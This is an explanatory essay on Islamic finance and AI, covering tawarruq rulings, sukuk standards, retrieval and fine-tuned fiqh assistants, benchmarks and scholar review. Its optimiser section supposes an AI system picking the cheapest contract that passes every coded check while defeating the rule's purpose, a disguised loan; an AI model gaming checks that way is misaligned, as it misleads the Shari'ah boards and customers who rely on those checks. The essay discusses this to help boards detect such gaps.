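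The International Islamic Fiqh Academy went further in 2009 with Resolution No. 179, *Essence and Types of Tawaruq (Fiqh Compliant vs Bank Structured)*, which permitted the classical form and prohibited the organised one. The Academy objected that the financier and the customer collude, explicitly, implicitly or by custom, to exchange cash now for a larger debt later, which is riba. It also prohibited the inverse arrangement, in which the bank needs the cash. For example, a saver might sell metal to the bank on credit for $10,400, and the bank would immediately resell it for $10,000. The saver would in effect earn 4% on a deposit. The Academy recommended that banks set up funds for interest-free loans.

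In *Strengthen the practice, rather than prohibiting it*, published in Islamic Finance News, a Shari'ah scholar defends the organised form. He argues that all modern finance is organised, and that AAOIFI would not have written a standard for something forbidden in itself. He thinks the real problem is that banks break the rules of sale. He says one broker used spoiled Russian aluminium that had been in storage for more than ten years because nobody would buy it. Some sellers were not prepared to deliver the metal even if the buyer asked, and some brokers refused audits that could have shown whether it went back to them. He wants banks to correct these violations and keep the product.

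He also argues that tawarruq meets a need. Some land in Malaysia has no separate title, and under the practice he describes, a bank cannot finance the purchase of such land by buying and reselling it. The customer can get cash through tawarruq or go to a conventional bank. Malaysia's central bank, BNM, also issued official rules for tawarruq in *Tawarruq* (2015).

The defence is convincing in that a sale does not become riba because someone drew up the paperwork in advance, but it does not answer the Academy's main objection. Suppose the bank corrects every violation, so that the aluminium is sound, deliverable and sold only once. If everyone still knows that the customer will sell it within the minute for $10,000, the collusion the Academy describes remains. The objection would be answered if customers could keep the metal at reasonable cost and some of them did.

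Giving the customer a real right to keep the metal would cost far more than brokers charge. In *Islamic Finance: Connecting Originating Flow to Domestic Market Infrastructure* (2026), Itkin and Bulda report that brokers charge as little as $5 per $1 million of metal, or five cents on $10,000. Suppose a broker promises to buy the metal for $10,000 at any time in the next day, but the customer may keep it if he prefers. If the price typically moves by 1% a day, a common approximation puts the value of this promise at 0.4 × 1% × $10,000, or about $40, which is 800 times the fee. Itkin and Bulda, who put the ratio at a thousand, conclude that a real right to keep the metal is economically impossible at such prices. They work for a company that sells a competing platform, but the arithmetic doesn't depend on that.

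### What an optimiser would choose

An *optimiser* is a program that searches for the option with the highest score. Suppose a bank tells one to find the contract *x* with the highest net gain among those that pass every check:

maximise gain(*x*) − cost(*x*), provided that *x* passes checks 1, 2, …, *n*

The purpose of the checks appears nowhere in this instruction. The invented figures below show what follows from that.

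| Way to supply $10,000 for a year | Expected gain | Cost | Net gain | Passes the sale or partnership checks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan at 10% | $1,000 | $5 | $995 | No |
| Organised tawarruq | $1,000 | $15 | $985 | Yes |
| Tawarruq in which the customer finds his own buyer | $1,000 | $90 | $910 | Yes |
| Partnership in the customer's shop | $1,100 | $350 | $750 | Yes |

The optimiser picks organised tawarruq without any intent to evade the law. A loan is usually the cheapest way to supply cash, so the cheapest contract that passes the checks will tend to be the one that differs least from a loan. If a programmer adds a check that bars the bank's agent, the optimiser moves to the next cheapest version, such as the app with the "sell now" button.

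This risk is theoretical, as there seems to be no documented case of an AI system in an Islamic bank designing a contract that satisfies the rules and defeats their purpose. Human bankers built organised tawarruq without AI, but a program could try thousands of variants in the time a product team needs to draft one. An LLM is not a pure optimiser and might warn the bank about the Academy's resolution. But the bank would still be optimising for profit within the rules if it had the LLM draft 50 products and launched the most profitable one that passed.

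The closest documented parallel comes from tax law. In *Can AI expose tax loopholes?* (2025), Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles translated selected company and tax rules from several countries into code. They gave a search program an American company with a patent and let it found subsidiaries, license the patent or transfer it. The program tried sequences of these moves, increasingly favouring those that left more profit after tax and set-up costs. The researchers had fixed the sales revenue in each country, from $700 million in the United States to $30 million in Ireland, so among companies that sold in all the countries, only legal structure could make one much more profitable than another.

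Some structures did far better. A second program looked for what the most profitable ones had in common and found a company based in Ireland but managed from Bermuda. That company licensed the patent to a Dutch company, which licensed it to the others. This is the core of the "Double Irish with the Dutch Sandwich", a scheme that companies used from roughly 2000 to 2020 to avoid billions of dollars in tax.

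The experiment only partly supports the argument. Fratrič and colleagues built it around a scheme they already knew, so it shows that a search can rediscover a loophole, but finding a new one may be harder. The search also used rules that people had formalised, and the language models the researchers tested for translating rules into code were not reliable enough.

The method was designed to help lawmakers find loopholes, and an Islamic bank could use it the same way. Before connecting an AI model to its payment system, the bank could search for the cheapest contract that its coded rules allow and show the result to its Shari'ah board. If the search finds a loan disguised as a trade in aluminium, the board will know what the rules fail to prevent.

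### What an automated sequence proves

IslaFi, a company in Dubai, runs automated tawarruq for corporate clients on a blockchain. Its product, Digital Murabaha, uses *tokens*, digital records that represent ownership of an asset. The Bahraini advisory firm Shariyah Review Bureau certified that the platform's structure follows the principles for mark-up sales and genuine transfer of ownership, according to a press release on Zawya. Clients may use only tokens of assets that a Shari'ah board has approved, and an institution may take delivery of the token.

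IslaFi claims more on its website, where it describes the technology as "enforcing and proving compliance in real-time". Like the state machine for the car sale, the sequence can show that the steps ran in the certified order.

A shared record would also help prevent the reuse of warrants, which are documents of title to metal. The Dubai Financial Services Authority (DFSA) investigated a broking desk that supplied banks with warrants for murabaha transactions. The DFSA (2022) reported that the desk handed out numbers from warrants it had already used for two years and nine months. The banks' files would have shown a purchase and a sale in the right order, but the banks would not have held current title to the metal. A registry that gives each warrant one owner at a time would block such reuse if the warehouse also recognises the registry. Such registries don't require a blockchain. DMCC Tradeflow,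 which registers ownership of commodities stored in the United Arab Emirates, has held a Shari'ah certificate since 2013, according to Dubai Media Office's *DMCC Tradeflow secures Shariah certification*.

But the Academy's objection to organised tawarruq was not about the order of the steps. To answer it, IslaFi would have to show that a client can stop after the purchase and keep the asset, that the buyer is independent, and that the token does not regularly return to the original seller. The right to take delivery is a good sign, but it also matters how many clients have used it.

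Speed also counts against the platform here. IslaFi advertises that the transfer of ownership, settlement and delivery happen "sequentially and immediately". Suppose the asset's price typically moves by 1.5% a day, or $150 on $10,000. Random price movements grow roughly with the square root of time, so over ten seconds the typical movement is about $1.60:

$150 × √(10 ÷ 86,400) ≈ $1.60

A client who owns the asset for ten seconds bears almost none of the risk that distinguishes an owner from a borrower. Faster and more reliable automation reduces this risk further, which makes the transaction more like a loan.

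### Standard 62 and real ownership

The same dispute affects sukuk on a much larger scale. Suppose a company raises $100 million by selling its headquarters to sukuk investors. It rents the building back for $5 million a year and promises to buy it back for $100 million after five years. By then the building is worth $70 million, but the company still pays $100 million. The investors have received the same payments as holders of a 5% bond.

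Sukuk of this kind are called *asset-based*. The building stays on the company's balance sheet, and investors depend on the company's ability to pay. In *asset-backed* sukuk, investors really own the building and take the gain or loss in its value. In November 2023, AAOIFI released a draft of Shari'ah Standard No. 62 that proposed moving the market toward asset-backed sukuk. Baker McKenzie's *Shariah Standard 62* explains that the draft requires an actual transfer of ownership in sukuk based on leases.

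Supporters argue that the draft only restores an old rule. An article in Dawn says some issuers were using guarantees to secure fixed returns in partnership-based sukuk, even though fiqh forbids this.

The objections are mostly practical. In *Sukuk at a turning point* (Naoufal, 2026), Khurram Hilal of Standard Chartered says sukuk became investable worldwide because they resemble bonds. Governments may be unable or unwilling to hand over an asset such as an airport. The rating agency Fitch warned that it could not rate sukuk whose repayment depended on the asset's market price (Zawya, *AAOIFI Standard 62's final form, adoption to determine impact on sukuk*). Owning the asset might protect investors if the company goes bankrupt, since its other creditors could not claim the asset, but Bashar Al Natoor of Fitch points out that courts in the main sukuk countries have hardly tested this.

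These objections are reasons the change would be costly, but they do not show that the current structure shares risk. Several imply that it doesn't, because the reason they give for keeping it is that investors want a bond.

Standard 62 is not in force. AAOIFI announced in an April 2025 press release that it was amending the draft. Later that year, EnterpriseAM reported that AAOIFI's secretary general had told Bloomberg "We have put it on hold" and promised at least one more round of consultation. Naoufal found it still in draft in June 2026. Simpson and Ahlesaadat (2026), in *The Future Of Islamic Finance*, report that a Saudi government sukuk of September 2025 followed the draft and attracted far more demand than it could meet, but that issuers in the United Arab Emirates have scaled back the transfer clauses they had begun to add.

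A programmer might try to avoid the argument about ownership by measuring risk directly:

exposure = change in what the financier receives ÷ change in the asset's value

If the building loses $30 million in value, holders of the asset-based sukuk lose nothing, so their exposure is 0. Holders who own the building and sell it at market value lose $30 million, so their exposure is 1. A program could calculate this exposure for any contract and reject contracts where it is near 0.

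A test based on exposure to price risk would also reject the ordinary murabaha, in which the bank stops bearing price risk once it has delivered the car. A bet on the price of aluminium would easily pass, though it is gambling. Checking exposure can flag contracts that deserve a closer look, but it can't replace the rules on sales.

### Purposes as a constraint

If contracts can satisfy the rules too easily, perhaps the bank should also give its AI system the purposes of the law. Zulkepli and colleagues recommend these purposes as a "guiding lens" for adopting AI and require that its use serve *maslaha*, the public interest. They also cite the maxim that preventing harm takes precedence over gaining benefit. To turn this guidance into a constraint, a programmer has to know what *maslaha* means, and the term has two broad readings.

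On a utility-based reading, maslaha is an action's total benefit minus its harm, and rulings are a means to it. Al-Tufi, a jurist who died in 1316, came closest to this view when he argued that the public interest could prevail over a text in worldly dealings. On a duty-based reading, people serve the law's purposes by keeping its rulings, and they may weigh benefits only where the rulings leave them a choice. Al-Ghazali is nearer to this view, since he defined maslaha as preserving the law's purposes, which may differ from what people consider beneficial.

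Systems built on the two readings can give different advice. Suppose the customer who owes $11,000 through tawarruq could have borrowed the same $10,000 from a conventional bank and repaid $10,600. The loan would have saved him $400, and protecting wealth is one of the purposes of Shari'ah, so a system built on the utility-based reading may recommend riba. Its designer could reply that riba also harms society, but he would then have to put a figure on that harm. If he made the figure large enough to outweigh any saving, he would be restoring the ban on riba.

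Measurement is hard even where no ruling is at stake. Suppose a customer needs the $10,000 for an operation, and the system scores tawarruq at +8 for the protection of life and −10 for the protection of wealth, because he is already deep in debt. With equal weights the total is −2 and the system refuses, but if life counts double the total is +6 and it approves. Jurists have ranked the purposes, but a ranking doesn't determine how much more one counts than another, so whoever sets the weights decides the case. An optimiser can also exploit the score. If it earns points for financing "linked to real assets", it can earn them with a tawarruq that trades aluminium in a warehouse.

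The duty-based reading suggests a safer design. The system may use the purposes of Shari'ah to stop a contract that passes the rules, or to refer it to a scholar, but never to approve a contract that fails them. It then cannot override the ban on riba, however large the benefit it calculates. Fiqh lets necessity lift some prohibitions, but under this design scholars still make that decision. The bank will lose some lawful business because the system will wrongly flag some acceptable contracts.

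Even a one-way constraint can override a settled ruling, because the system may block what a board has permitted. If a programmer in Malaysia blocks all organised tawarruq because of the Academy's resolution, he overrules scholars who allowed it under the central bank's rules. The board has to decide which position the system follows.

AAOIFI's standard contains a more modest version of the idea. It treats tawarruq as an exception for real need, and its appendix tells banks to keep it for customers whom other contracts, such as partnerships or leases, cannot serve. A program can apply part of this by asking customers what the money is for. The program would then offer a murabaha to someone who wants a car and let the buyer of the Malaysian land continue with tawarruq.

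With one line of code, the program can also calculate the share of a bank's new financing that is tawarruq each month and send it to the board. If that share is 70%, the exception has become the main business, even though every contract passed its checks. Nobody could discover this by examining the contracts one at a time.

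## Sources, rule sets and training data chosen by experts

One Shari'ah board may allow tawarruq only for customers in real need, while another may follow the Academy and reject organised tawarruq altogether. An AI model can reliably apply a board's position only if someone supplies it. Otherwise, the model's answers draw on whatever rulings were in its training text.

A bank can give a model its scholars' knowledge in two ways. In *retrieval-augmented generation*, a program searches a collection approved by scholars and gives the model the passages it finds, along with the question. In *fine-tuning*, engineers train an existing model further on examples verified by experts. Retrieval makes rulings easier to check and correct, because the bank can show a retrieved passage to a customer and replace it the same day. After fine-tuning, nobody can look up or delete a ruling in the model, because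 what it learns is spread over a huge number of weights.

An early comparison favoured fine-tuning over retrieval. *Building Domain-Specific LLMs Faithful To The Islamic Worldview* (Patel, Kane and Patel, 2023) measured how closely GPT-3.5's answers to 100 questions resembled those of scholars on the website IslamQA. Letting the model search about 54,000 *hadiths*, reports of what the Prophet said or did, made almost no difference (a score of 0.344, against 0.352 without the search), while fine-tuning it on 400 other IslamQA answers raised the score to 0.403. This measure favours fine-tuning, because a model trained on IslamQA's answers will naturally sound like IslamQA. The search also covered only hadiths, which are the evidence from which jurists derive rulings, while a customer with a late fee needs the ruling itself. Later systems therefore search fatwas and books of fiqh as well.

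### One question through Fanar-Sadiq

The Qatar Computing Research Institute's Fanar-Sadiq is an assistant that answers Islamic questions in Arabic and English. Abbas, Ouzzani and colleagues (2026) report in *Fanar-Sadiq* that it was used about 1.9 million times in less than a year. A customer might ask it, "I paid my car instalment late. May the bank charge me $50?"

1. *Islamic or not.* A classifier sends Islamic questions to Fanar-Sadiq and all others to a general assistant. On 1,716 test questions, it recognised 92.4% of the Islamic ones, so it would have sent about one in 13 to the wrong place. This customer's question is at risk because it does not mention Islam.
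2. *Type of question.* A language model assigns the question to one of nine types, such as a request for a ruling, a verse or a zakat calculation. If the model's stated confidence is below 50%, a second method compares the question with stored examples of each type.
3. *Search.* The program turns the question into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and fetches the passages with the most similar embeddings, by default up to 12.
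4. *Draft.* The model writes an answer that separates the ruling from the evidence. It tags each claim with the number of the passage it relies on.
5. *Quotation.* If the answer quotes the Qur'an, for example 2:280 on giving a debtor time, the model can request the verse from a database, which returns the exact text.
6. *Citation.* The program matches the tags with the passages and attaches a list of sources.

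The second step chose the right type for 90.1% of 705 real questions. GPT-5 without the backup method got 89.3% right, about six fewer questions.

The verse lookup is ordinary code, so it returns the exact words. For verses the model quotes from memory instead, *Fanar 2.0* (Abbas, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), an account of the wider platform, describes markers around the quotations and a validation step after the model has finished writing. The developers list better checks on hadith quotations as future work.

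No such code protects the sentence around the quotation. The model could quote 2:280 correctly and still conclude that the bank may charge $50 for the extra time. As Abbas and colleagues describe it, the citation step identifies the passage behind a tag but does not test whether the passage supports the claim.

### The calculators

A question about zakat takes a different route. The model extracts the amounts from the customer's message, and ordinary code does the rest. Zakat on money is 2.5% a year, due only from people whose wealth reaches a minimum called the *nisab*:

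nisab = the lower of (85 g × gold price) and (595 g × silver price)

Suppose gold costs $100 a gram and silver $1. The gold threshold is then $8,500 and the silver threshold $595. A customer with $5,000 in savings and $1,000 in debts has $4,000 after debts, so the calculator shows that she owes $100. Under the gold threshold alone, she would owe nothing. Abbas and colleagues chose the lower threshold because some scholars prefer it as more beneficial to the poor. A board that adopts the calculator can rely on its multiplication, but should know that it contains this juristic choice.

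The inheritance calculator takes 27 inputs and, in disputed cases, returns a separate distribution for each view. The developers compared its results with published fatwas from IslamWeb, using GPT-5 to judge whether they agreed, and found agreement in 90.8% of 883 cases. In a second run, which used a different method to read and judge the fatwas, agreement was 84.5%. If the calculator was the same both times, the six-point gap comes from the language models used with it, and the calculator's own error rate remains uncertain.

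### What retrieval adds

Abbas and colleagues compared the whole system with Fanar, the language model it builds on, used alone, and with leading commercial models. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Test | Fanar alone | Fanar-Sadiq | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Islamic culture (multiple choice) | 72.5 | 85.5 | 82.3 | 84.4 |
| Inheritance (multiple choice) | 63.5 | 72.2 | 93.0 | 94.5 |
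| Islamic ethics (multiple choice) | 83.2 | 94.2 | 95.2 | 95.6 |
| Islamic knowledge (written) | 48.2 | 65.4 | 51.2 | 56.6 |
| Financial fatwas (written) | 44.5 | 65.1 | 63.6 | 67.0 |
| Average | 62.4 | 76.5 | 77.1 | 79.6 |

The test on financial fatwas matters most to a bank. It uses SAHM's 2,000 questions, and GPT-4.1 judges the answers. Retrieval and the other tools raised Fanar's score by about 20 points, which brought it level with much stronger models, but about a third of the answers still failed.

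The comparison has two weaknesses. The commercial models had to answer from memory, so the table does not show how well Gemini would do with the same collection. The collection also contains contemporary fatwas, possibly including some that the test questions were based on. Finding the original fatwa is useful to a customer who asks the same question, but it is easier than answering a new question.

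The inheritance result is surprising because the system has a calculator. Abbas and colleagues suspect that the system computes the right shares and then picks the wrong answer option. That cannot explain its poor result in *MAWARITH*, where it had no options to choose from. In that test, the system may have failed to send the questions to the calculator or given it the wrong list of relatives.

An outside test suggests where retrieval helps most. Abdelaal, Al Haffar and colleagues (2026), in *IslamicMMLU*, gave 26 models multiple-choice questions on the Qur'an, hadith and fiqh, including Fanar-Sadiq and two plain versions of Fanar:

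| Model | Qur'an | Hadith | Fiqh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fanar-C-2-27B | 41.9% | 60.7% | 59.5% |
| Fanar | 56.9% | 66.5% | 74.5% |
| Fanar-Sadiq | 94.4% | 72.9% | 77.4% |

Fanar-Sadiq's largest gain was on the Qur'an, where many questions can be answered by finding the right verse. On fiqh, it beat the better of the plain models by only three points. The fiqh questions cover prayer, family law and other subjects but have no category for commercial contracts, so the results provide little evidence of how well it would handle murabaha.

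Retrieval may not raise accuracy at all for a model that already has extensive knowledge. *Ansari* (Kadous, Elsayed and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that has handled more than 140,000 conversations since June 2023. For each question, its model can make up to ten searches of the Qur'an, hadith collections, Qur'anic commentary and a fiqh encyclopedia of about 18,000 pages. When Elmahjub and colleagues ran their test of Islamic law on it, the assistant answered 64.5% of the questions correctly and hallucinated in 21.4%. GPT-5 without retrieval had answered 67.7% correctly and hallucinated in 21.3%.

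One likely reason is that the questions and the sources don't match. The test covers three Shi'i schools, while Ansari's prompt makes it an assistant in the Sunni tradition. Another likely reason is that the rule to cite only retrieved texts is an instruction in the prompt, which the model can break.

### Missed, misapplied and out of context

Asl and Bidgoli (2025), in *FARSIQA*, sorted the failures of their Islamic retrieval system by cause. Search errors caused 27.9% of the failures. Errors in writing the answer caused 54.9%, including some answers that relied on the wrong passage when the right one was also available. The remaining 17.2% came from steps in between, such as splitting up a complex question or discarding a relevant passage.

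A search can miss the relevant text if the customer uses different words from those in the text. For example, if the contract calls the $50 an "administration fee" and the customer repeats that phrase, the search may return passages about lawful charges for services and miss AAOIFI's rule on late payment. The answer will then be wrong even though its citations are genuine. A developer can reduce this risk by searching for several wordings of the question or by asking the customer to paste in the clause.

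A model can also misapply a sound text. Given AAOIFI's late-payment rule, a model might answer, "Yes, the bank may charge you $50", and leave out that the money has to go to charity. The customer could check the citation and notice the omission, but he is more likely to trust the answer because it cites an AAOIFI standard.

The third failure is specific to fatwas. Suppose a father tells a mufti that his daughter needs an operation and that nobody will lend him the money without interest. The mufti allows the loan because of necessity. A year later, another man asks a chatbot whether he may borrow at interest because he "needs" a car, and the search returns the mufti's permission. This is more likely if the collection splits long texts into pieces, because the permission and the mention of the operation may be in different pieces. Keeping the whole question and answer together helps, but a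 search still can't recover things the mufti learned in conversation and never wrote down, which he sometimes relies on.

These errors compound. If the system has a 90% chance each of picking the right route, finding the right passage and applying it correctly, and the failures are independent, it gets all three steps right in only 73% of cases.

Searching the open web may also bring up different evidence for the same prompt depending on the user's location, according to *AI and Authenticity in Islamic Research* (2026). A fixed collection at least ensures that customers in Jakarta and Amman search the same texts.

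Someone still has to approve those texts. Abbas and colleagues say in one place that Fanar-Sadiq's collection has more than 50,000 documents and in another that it has more than 500,000, while *Fanar 2.0* gives over two million. The figures may count different things or describe different versions. A panel of scholars could hardly read even 50,000 documents, so it can only approve whole sources, such as a fatwa website or a series of books.

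A bank needs far fewer texts than a general fatwa service. AAOIFI's compendium, the central bank's rules and the resolutions of the bank's own board are together short enough for a few scholars to read in full. A chatbot limited to these texts would have to decline to answer many questions. That is acceptable for a bank, whose customers mostly ask about its own products, but it would make a general fatwa service nearly useless.

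### How SAHM turned standards into questions

Retrieval can use a standard as it stands, but fine-tuning and testing need questions with correct answers. Elbadry and colleagues produced them from AAOIFI's compendium in five steps:

1. Gemini 2.5 Pro transcribed the scanned Arabic pages, with instructions to copy them exactly and correct nothing.
2. Two experts in Islamic finance verified the text. In a 25% sample, 98.7% matched the original exactly. The other differences were small, such as spacing and punctuation, and none changed a ruling.
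3. The researchers grouped the text by subject, such as murabaha.
4. Gemini drafted questions and answers from each excerpt. Its instructions told it to add no outside knowledge and to keep every condition and exception.
5. Experts corrected and approved the drafts.

This procedure preserves the content of the standards well. It is less suited to testing whether a model can apply them, because the instructions also ruled out hypothetical scenarios that were not in the text. The set is therefore unlikely to include a question about a clause that sends a bank's late fees to the bank's own foundation, and a model could learn every answer in the set and still approve such a clause.

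The fatwas got a lighter check. Gemini shortened them and removed greetings, links and scholars' names, but kept the legal reasoning and Qur'an quotations. Two native Arabic speakers then reviewed 10% of the results in each category. This left 9,953 examples for training and 2,000 for testing. For the multiple-choice version of the test, annotators compared the questions with the fatwas, and the researchers removed the 5% that did not match.

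Removing the scholars' names makes the examples more uniform, but a model trained on them can learn that a contract is forbidden without learning who forbade it, which a customer needs to know. Eight of the 13 websites in the paper's list are Saudi, and the list includes only five countries, not the seven mentioned in the text. A bank in Pakistan or Malaysia that trained a model on this set could teach it mostly another country's rulings.

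### What fine-tuning changed

Elbadry and colleagues fine-tuned three Arabic models on SAHM's training examples using LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. The table shows the percentage of multiple-choice questions each model answered correctly before and after fine-tuning.

| Model | Business exams | Accounting exams | Fatwas |
|---|---|---|---|
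| ALLaM 7B | 68.31 → 93.99 | 44.91 → 71.40 | 74.40 → 74.45 |
| Jais-2 8B | 60.30 → 62.30 | 35.33 → 40.72 | 66.10 → 70.14 |
| SILMA 9B | 69.40 → 75.96 | 50.90 → 43.11 | 62.55 → 60.60 |

Training raised ALLaM's score on fatwas by the equivalent of one question in 2,000. Before training, that score had varied by almost three points between runs, so this is not an improvement, even though the training set contained nearly 10,000 fatwas and only 274 business questions.

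The business gain may be partly due to how the researchers built the test. They took both the training and test questions on business from the same ten exams. Examiners repeat favourite topics and phrasings, so a model can score better by learning these patterns without learning much about business. The business training questions were also multiple-choice, like the test, while the training fatwas were written questions and answers. Fine-tuning may therefore have improved written rulings in a way that the four-option test did not measure. Some support for this comes from Jais, whose grade for written fatwa answers rose from 2.5 to 4.7 out of 10, a large improvement but still too low for the model to give good advice.

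Elbadry and colleagues point out that the tuned ALLaM beats GPT-5 by 21 points on the business exams. GPT-5 leads by 16 points on the fatwa questions, so a bank should not treat the exam result as a measure of how well the models handle Shari'ah questions.

Fine-tuning seems most useful for teaching a small model the vocabulary and form of a recurring task. But a customer may ask about any ruling, and each ruling has its own conditions. The case for retrieval is stronger here, even though its measured gains are uneven, because a person can check the answer against the retrieved passage.

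### Which school should answer?

An approved collection may contain several correct answers to the same question. Abdelaal and colleagues tested which answer models choose when nobody tells them which school to follow. They wrote 800 questions, each with four options that give the rulings of the four Sunni schools. One question is whether a previously married woman may marry without a guardian. The Hanafi answer is yes, and the other three are no, in slightly different words.

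Gemini 3 Flash chose each school about equally often. GPT-5.1 chose the Hanbali option most often (35.6% of the time), and the Arabic models leaned towards the Hanafi option (32% to 33%). Abdelaal and colleagues suggest that the Arabic models learned from Gulf texts, which they assume are mostly Hanafi. This is doubtful, since the Hanbali school is the established one in Saudi Arabia and Qatar. Kadous and colleagues report that Ansari leans Shafi'i, although it is instructed to present the main positions without declaring one correct.

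The percentages are hard to interpret. In the marriage question, a model that followed the majority would never pick the Hanafi option, and its choice among the other three would depend on their wording, so equal shares are not a clear sign of neutrality. Equal shares would not help customers much either. If the four schools gave four different answers, a balanced model would give a Maliki customer the Maliki answer only a quarter of the time. It might also take one condition of a contract from the Hanafis and another from the Shafi'is, producing a contract that could be invalid in both schools.

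A bank should fix the answers to questions about its own products in advance, because its board has already ruled on the contract and the customer's school does not change the terms he signed. The bank can base these answers on the board's resolutions and a rule set that does not follow any single school, such as AAOIFI's standards.

Naming the school in the prompt is not enough. Abdelaal and colleagues found that models often gave another school's ruling even when the question named a school. Fanar-Sadiq answered 81.5% of the questions about Hanbali rulings correctly, but 71.9% of those about Hanafi rulings. A bank in Pakistan, where most Muslims are Hanafi, would need to know the Hanafi figure. It could also label every passage in its collection by school, so that searches return only Hanafi passages.

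Asking the user makes more sense for personal obligations such as zakat. But many people cannot name their school, and others may try each option until they like the result. The customer with $4,000 would save $100 by choosing the gold threshold. A service can discourage this by asking for the school before it shows any figures and by applying the same choice to later questions.

The remaining option is to show several answers, as Fanar-Sadiq's inheritance calculator does. Suppose a man dies with $60,000, and his heirs are a grandfather and a full brother. Under the Hanafi view the grandfather inherits everything, while under the majority view each heir gets $30,000. Showing both results is honest and keeps the software from deciding a dispute that jurists have left open. But the heirs have opposite interests and can't act on both answers, so a court or a scholar they both accept will have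 to choose.

Banks will face this problem less often than inheritance services. The schools seldom differ substantially on murabaha, so a board could record its choice on each disputed point.

### When a ruling changes

Even a carefully chosen collection goes out of date. Elmahjub and colleagues note that legal collections need continual updates to include new interpretations, which are common in finance. For example, a company with a debt ratio of 32.5% passed S&P's screen until September 2026, when the limit fell from 33% to 30%.

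The bank should keep the old text alongside the new one and record when the old one stopped applying. A customer who asks in October about buying the share needs the 30% limit, while an auditor examining a purchase made in August needs the 33% limit that applied then.

Embeddings are a poor way to tell the two versions apart. Their wording is nearly identical except for one number, so a search by meaning will rate them about equally relevant and may return either. The program should first use ordinary code to exclude every text that was not in force on the relevant date, and only then search the rest. This requires each passage to carry at least the following information:

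- who issued it, and for which country or institution;
- the school or rule set it belongs to;
- the dates on which it took effect and ceased to apply;
- whether it is a draft, in force, replaced or withdrawn;
- the text that replaced it, if there is one.

Abbas and colleagues list the information that Fanar-Sadiq attaches to each document, such as its author, language, category and web address. The list includes neither a date nor a school.

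Drafts need their own label because they can look more relevant than the rules in force. AAOIFI's draft Standard 62 discusses the ownership of sukuk assets at length, so a search on that subject could rank it first. The chatbot would then present the draft as a binding requirement, even though AAOIFI has put it on hold.

Fatwas are harder to track than standards. A mufti may change his mind and correct his own website while copies of the old answer remain on others. SAHM kept each fatwa's web address, so its developers could return to the page and look for a correction. A bank that has copied fatwas into its collection should also keep the addresses and check the pages regularly. It should record the scholar's name too, which SAHM removed.

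Deleting the source does not change what a fine-tuned model has already learned. The engineers have to either retrain the original model without the old example or train the fine-tuned model further on new examples that contradict it. In the second case, they also have to test whether the old ruling still comes up when a customer words the question differently. It is simpler to use retrieval for anything that may change and fine-tuning for what stays the same, such as terminology and the form of an answer.

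The model can change while the sources stay the same. Ansari's developers have moved it from GPT models to Anthropic's Claude and then to Google's Gemini. In Elmahjub and colleagues' test, an earlier version based on Claude answered 66.9% of the questions correctly and accepted 9.8% of the false premises. The version based on Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 64.5% correctly and accepted 3.9% of the false premises. Ansari has since switched to Gemini 3.5 Flash, so neither of these versions is still in use. A bank has to repeat its tests whenever its supplier replaces the model, even if no ruling has changed.

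## Review by scholars

A test can show that a bank's new model makes more mistakes than the old one, but someone who knows fiqh has to decide whether those mistakes are serious enough to keep it out of use, and how to resolve the hard cases that come up later. Scholars can step in at four stages.

| Kind of review | What the scholar judges | What he can prevent | What he is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
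| Approval before use | The design, source texts, coded rules and test results | The launch of a faulty system | Faults that no test covered, and later changes |
| Approval of each decision | One contract, answer or trade before it takes effect | That particular error | Errors he has no time to look for |
| Review of flagged cases | The cases that the model or a coded rule stops | Errors that raise a flag | Errors that look normal |
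| Later sampling | A selection of finished cases | A repetition of the error | Rare errors outside the sample |

A novel product needs approval before use, because there are no past cases to test the system on and the model may not detect that anything is unusual. Suppose a bank plans to launch the tawarruq app with one recommended broker and a "sell now" button. Its Shari'ah board should see the app, the contracts and the test results before any customer uses the app. The board could then approve the first 50 transactions one by one. This could reveal a pattern that the documents could not show, such as all 50 customers selling their metal within a minute.

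A bank that signs 10,000 car murabahas a year probably uses only a few templates, so approving each contract separately would mostly mean rereading the same pages. For routine contracts like these, the board can instead approve each template once, and ordinary code can compare every contract with its template. A scholar then reads the contracts that depart from the template and a sample of the others.

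A scholar cannot approve each trade when a program sells within seconds of a price change, because the price will have moved again before he can answer. He has to approve limits in advance, such as which shares and types of order are permitted, and code has to block everything else. The program can still refer less urgent questions to him. When a company's debt rises above the permitted ratio, for example, the program can stop buying the share at once and send him the question of how quickly clients must sell.

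### When the system should refuse

If scholars review only flagged cases, something has to flag them. One trigger is abstention, when a system refuses to answer a question it cannot answer reliably enough. This protects the customer from a wrong answer, but he still needs a right one, so the system has to pass his question to a scholar. Elmahjub and colleagues argue that tests should treat abstention under uncertainty as responsible behaviour, and cite the FiqhQA benchmark as evidence.

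Atif, Askarbekuly and colleagues (2025), in *Sacred or Synthetic?*, built FiqhQA from a Kuwaiti encyclopedia of the four Sunni schools' rulings. They wrote 120 questions on subjects such as prayer, marriage and almsgiving. One asks about the funeral prayer for someone whose body is elsewhere. The Shafi'i and Hanbali schools hold that the law prescribes this prayer, while the Hanafi and Maliki schools hold that it does not. Asking every question for each school in Arabic and English gives 960 items.

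Six models answered all 960 questions in their own words. GPT-4o compared each answer with the reference and rated it fully right, partly right or wrong. The table leaves out the partly right answers.

| Model | English: fully right | English: wrong | Arabic: fully right | Arabic: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 46% | 17% | 28% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 41% | 16% | 26% | 23% |
| Fanar 9B | 37% | 26% | 28% | 24% |
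| Gemma 2 9B | 24% | 38% | 6% | 58% |
| ALLaM 7B | 24% | 40% | 9% | 46% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 15% | 39% | 7% | 47% |

All six models did worse in Arabic, although the rulings came from an Arabic book. The scores are probably somewhat too low, because an answer could be marked down to "partly right" for adding correct information. GPT-4o may have had an advantage, since it drafted the questions and reference answers, translated them and graded the results. None of the questions concerns banking. The models are now old, but the result about abstention is more lasting than their scores.

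For that test, Atif and colleagues used 96 of the items, 48 in each language, and reported results for the three best models. In a basic prompt, they warned the model that a wrong answer could do extreme harm and that it would go to jail if it did not say "I don't know" at the slightest doubt. In a strict prompt, they added that the user would also be imprisoned and fined.

| Model | Language | Prompt | Refused | Wrong | Wrong, as a share of answers given |
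|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Arabic | Basic | 90% | 1% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | Arabic | Strict | 38% | 30% | 48% |
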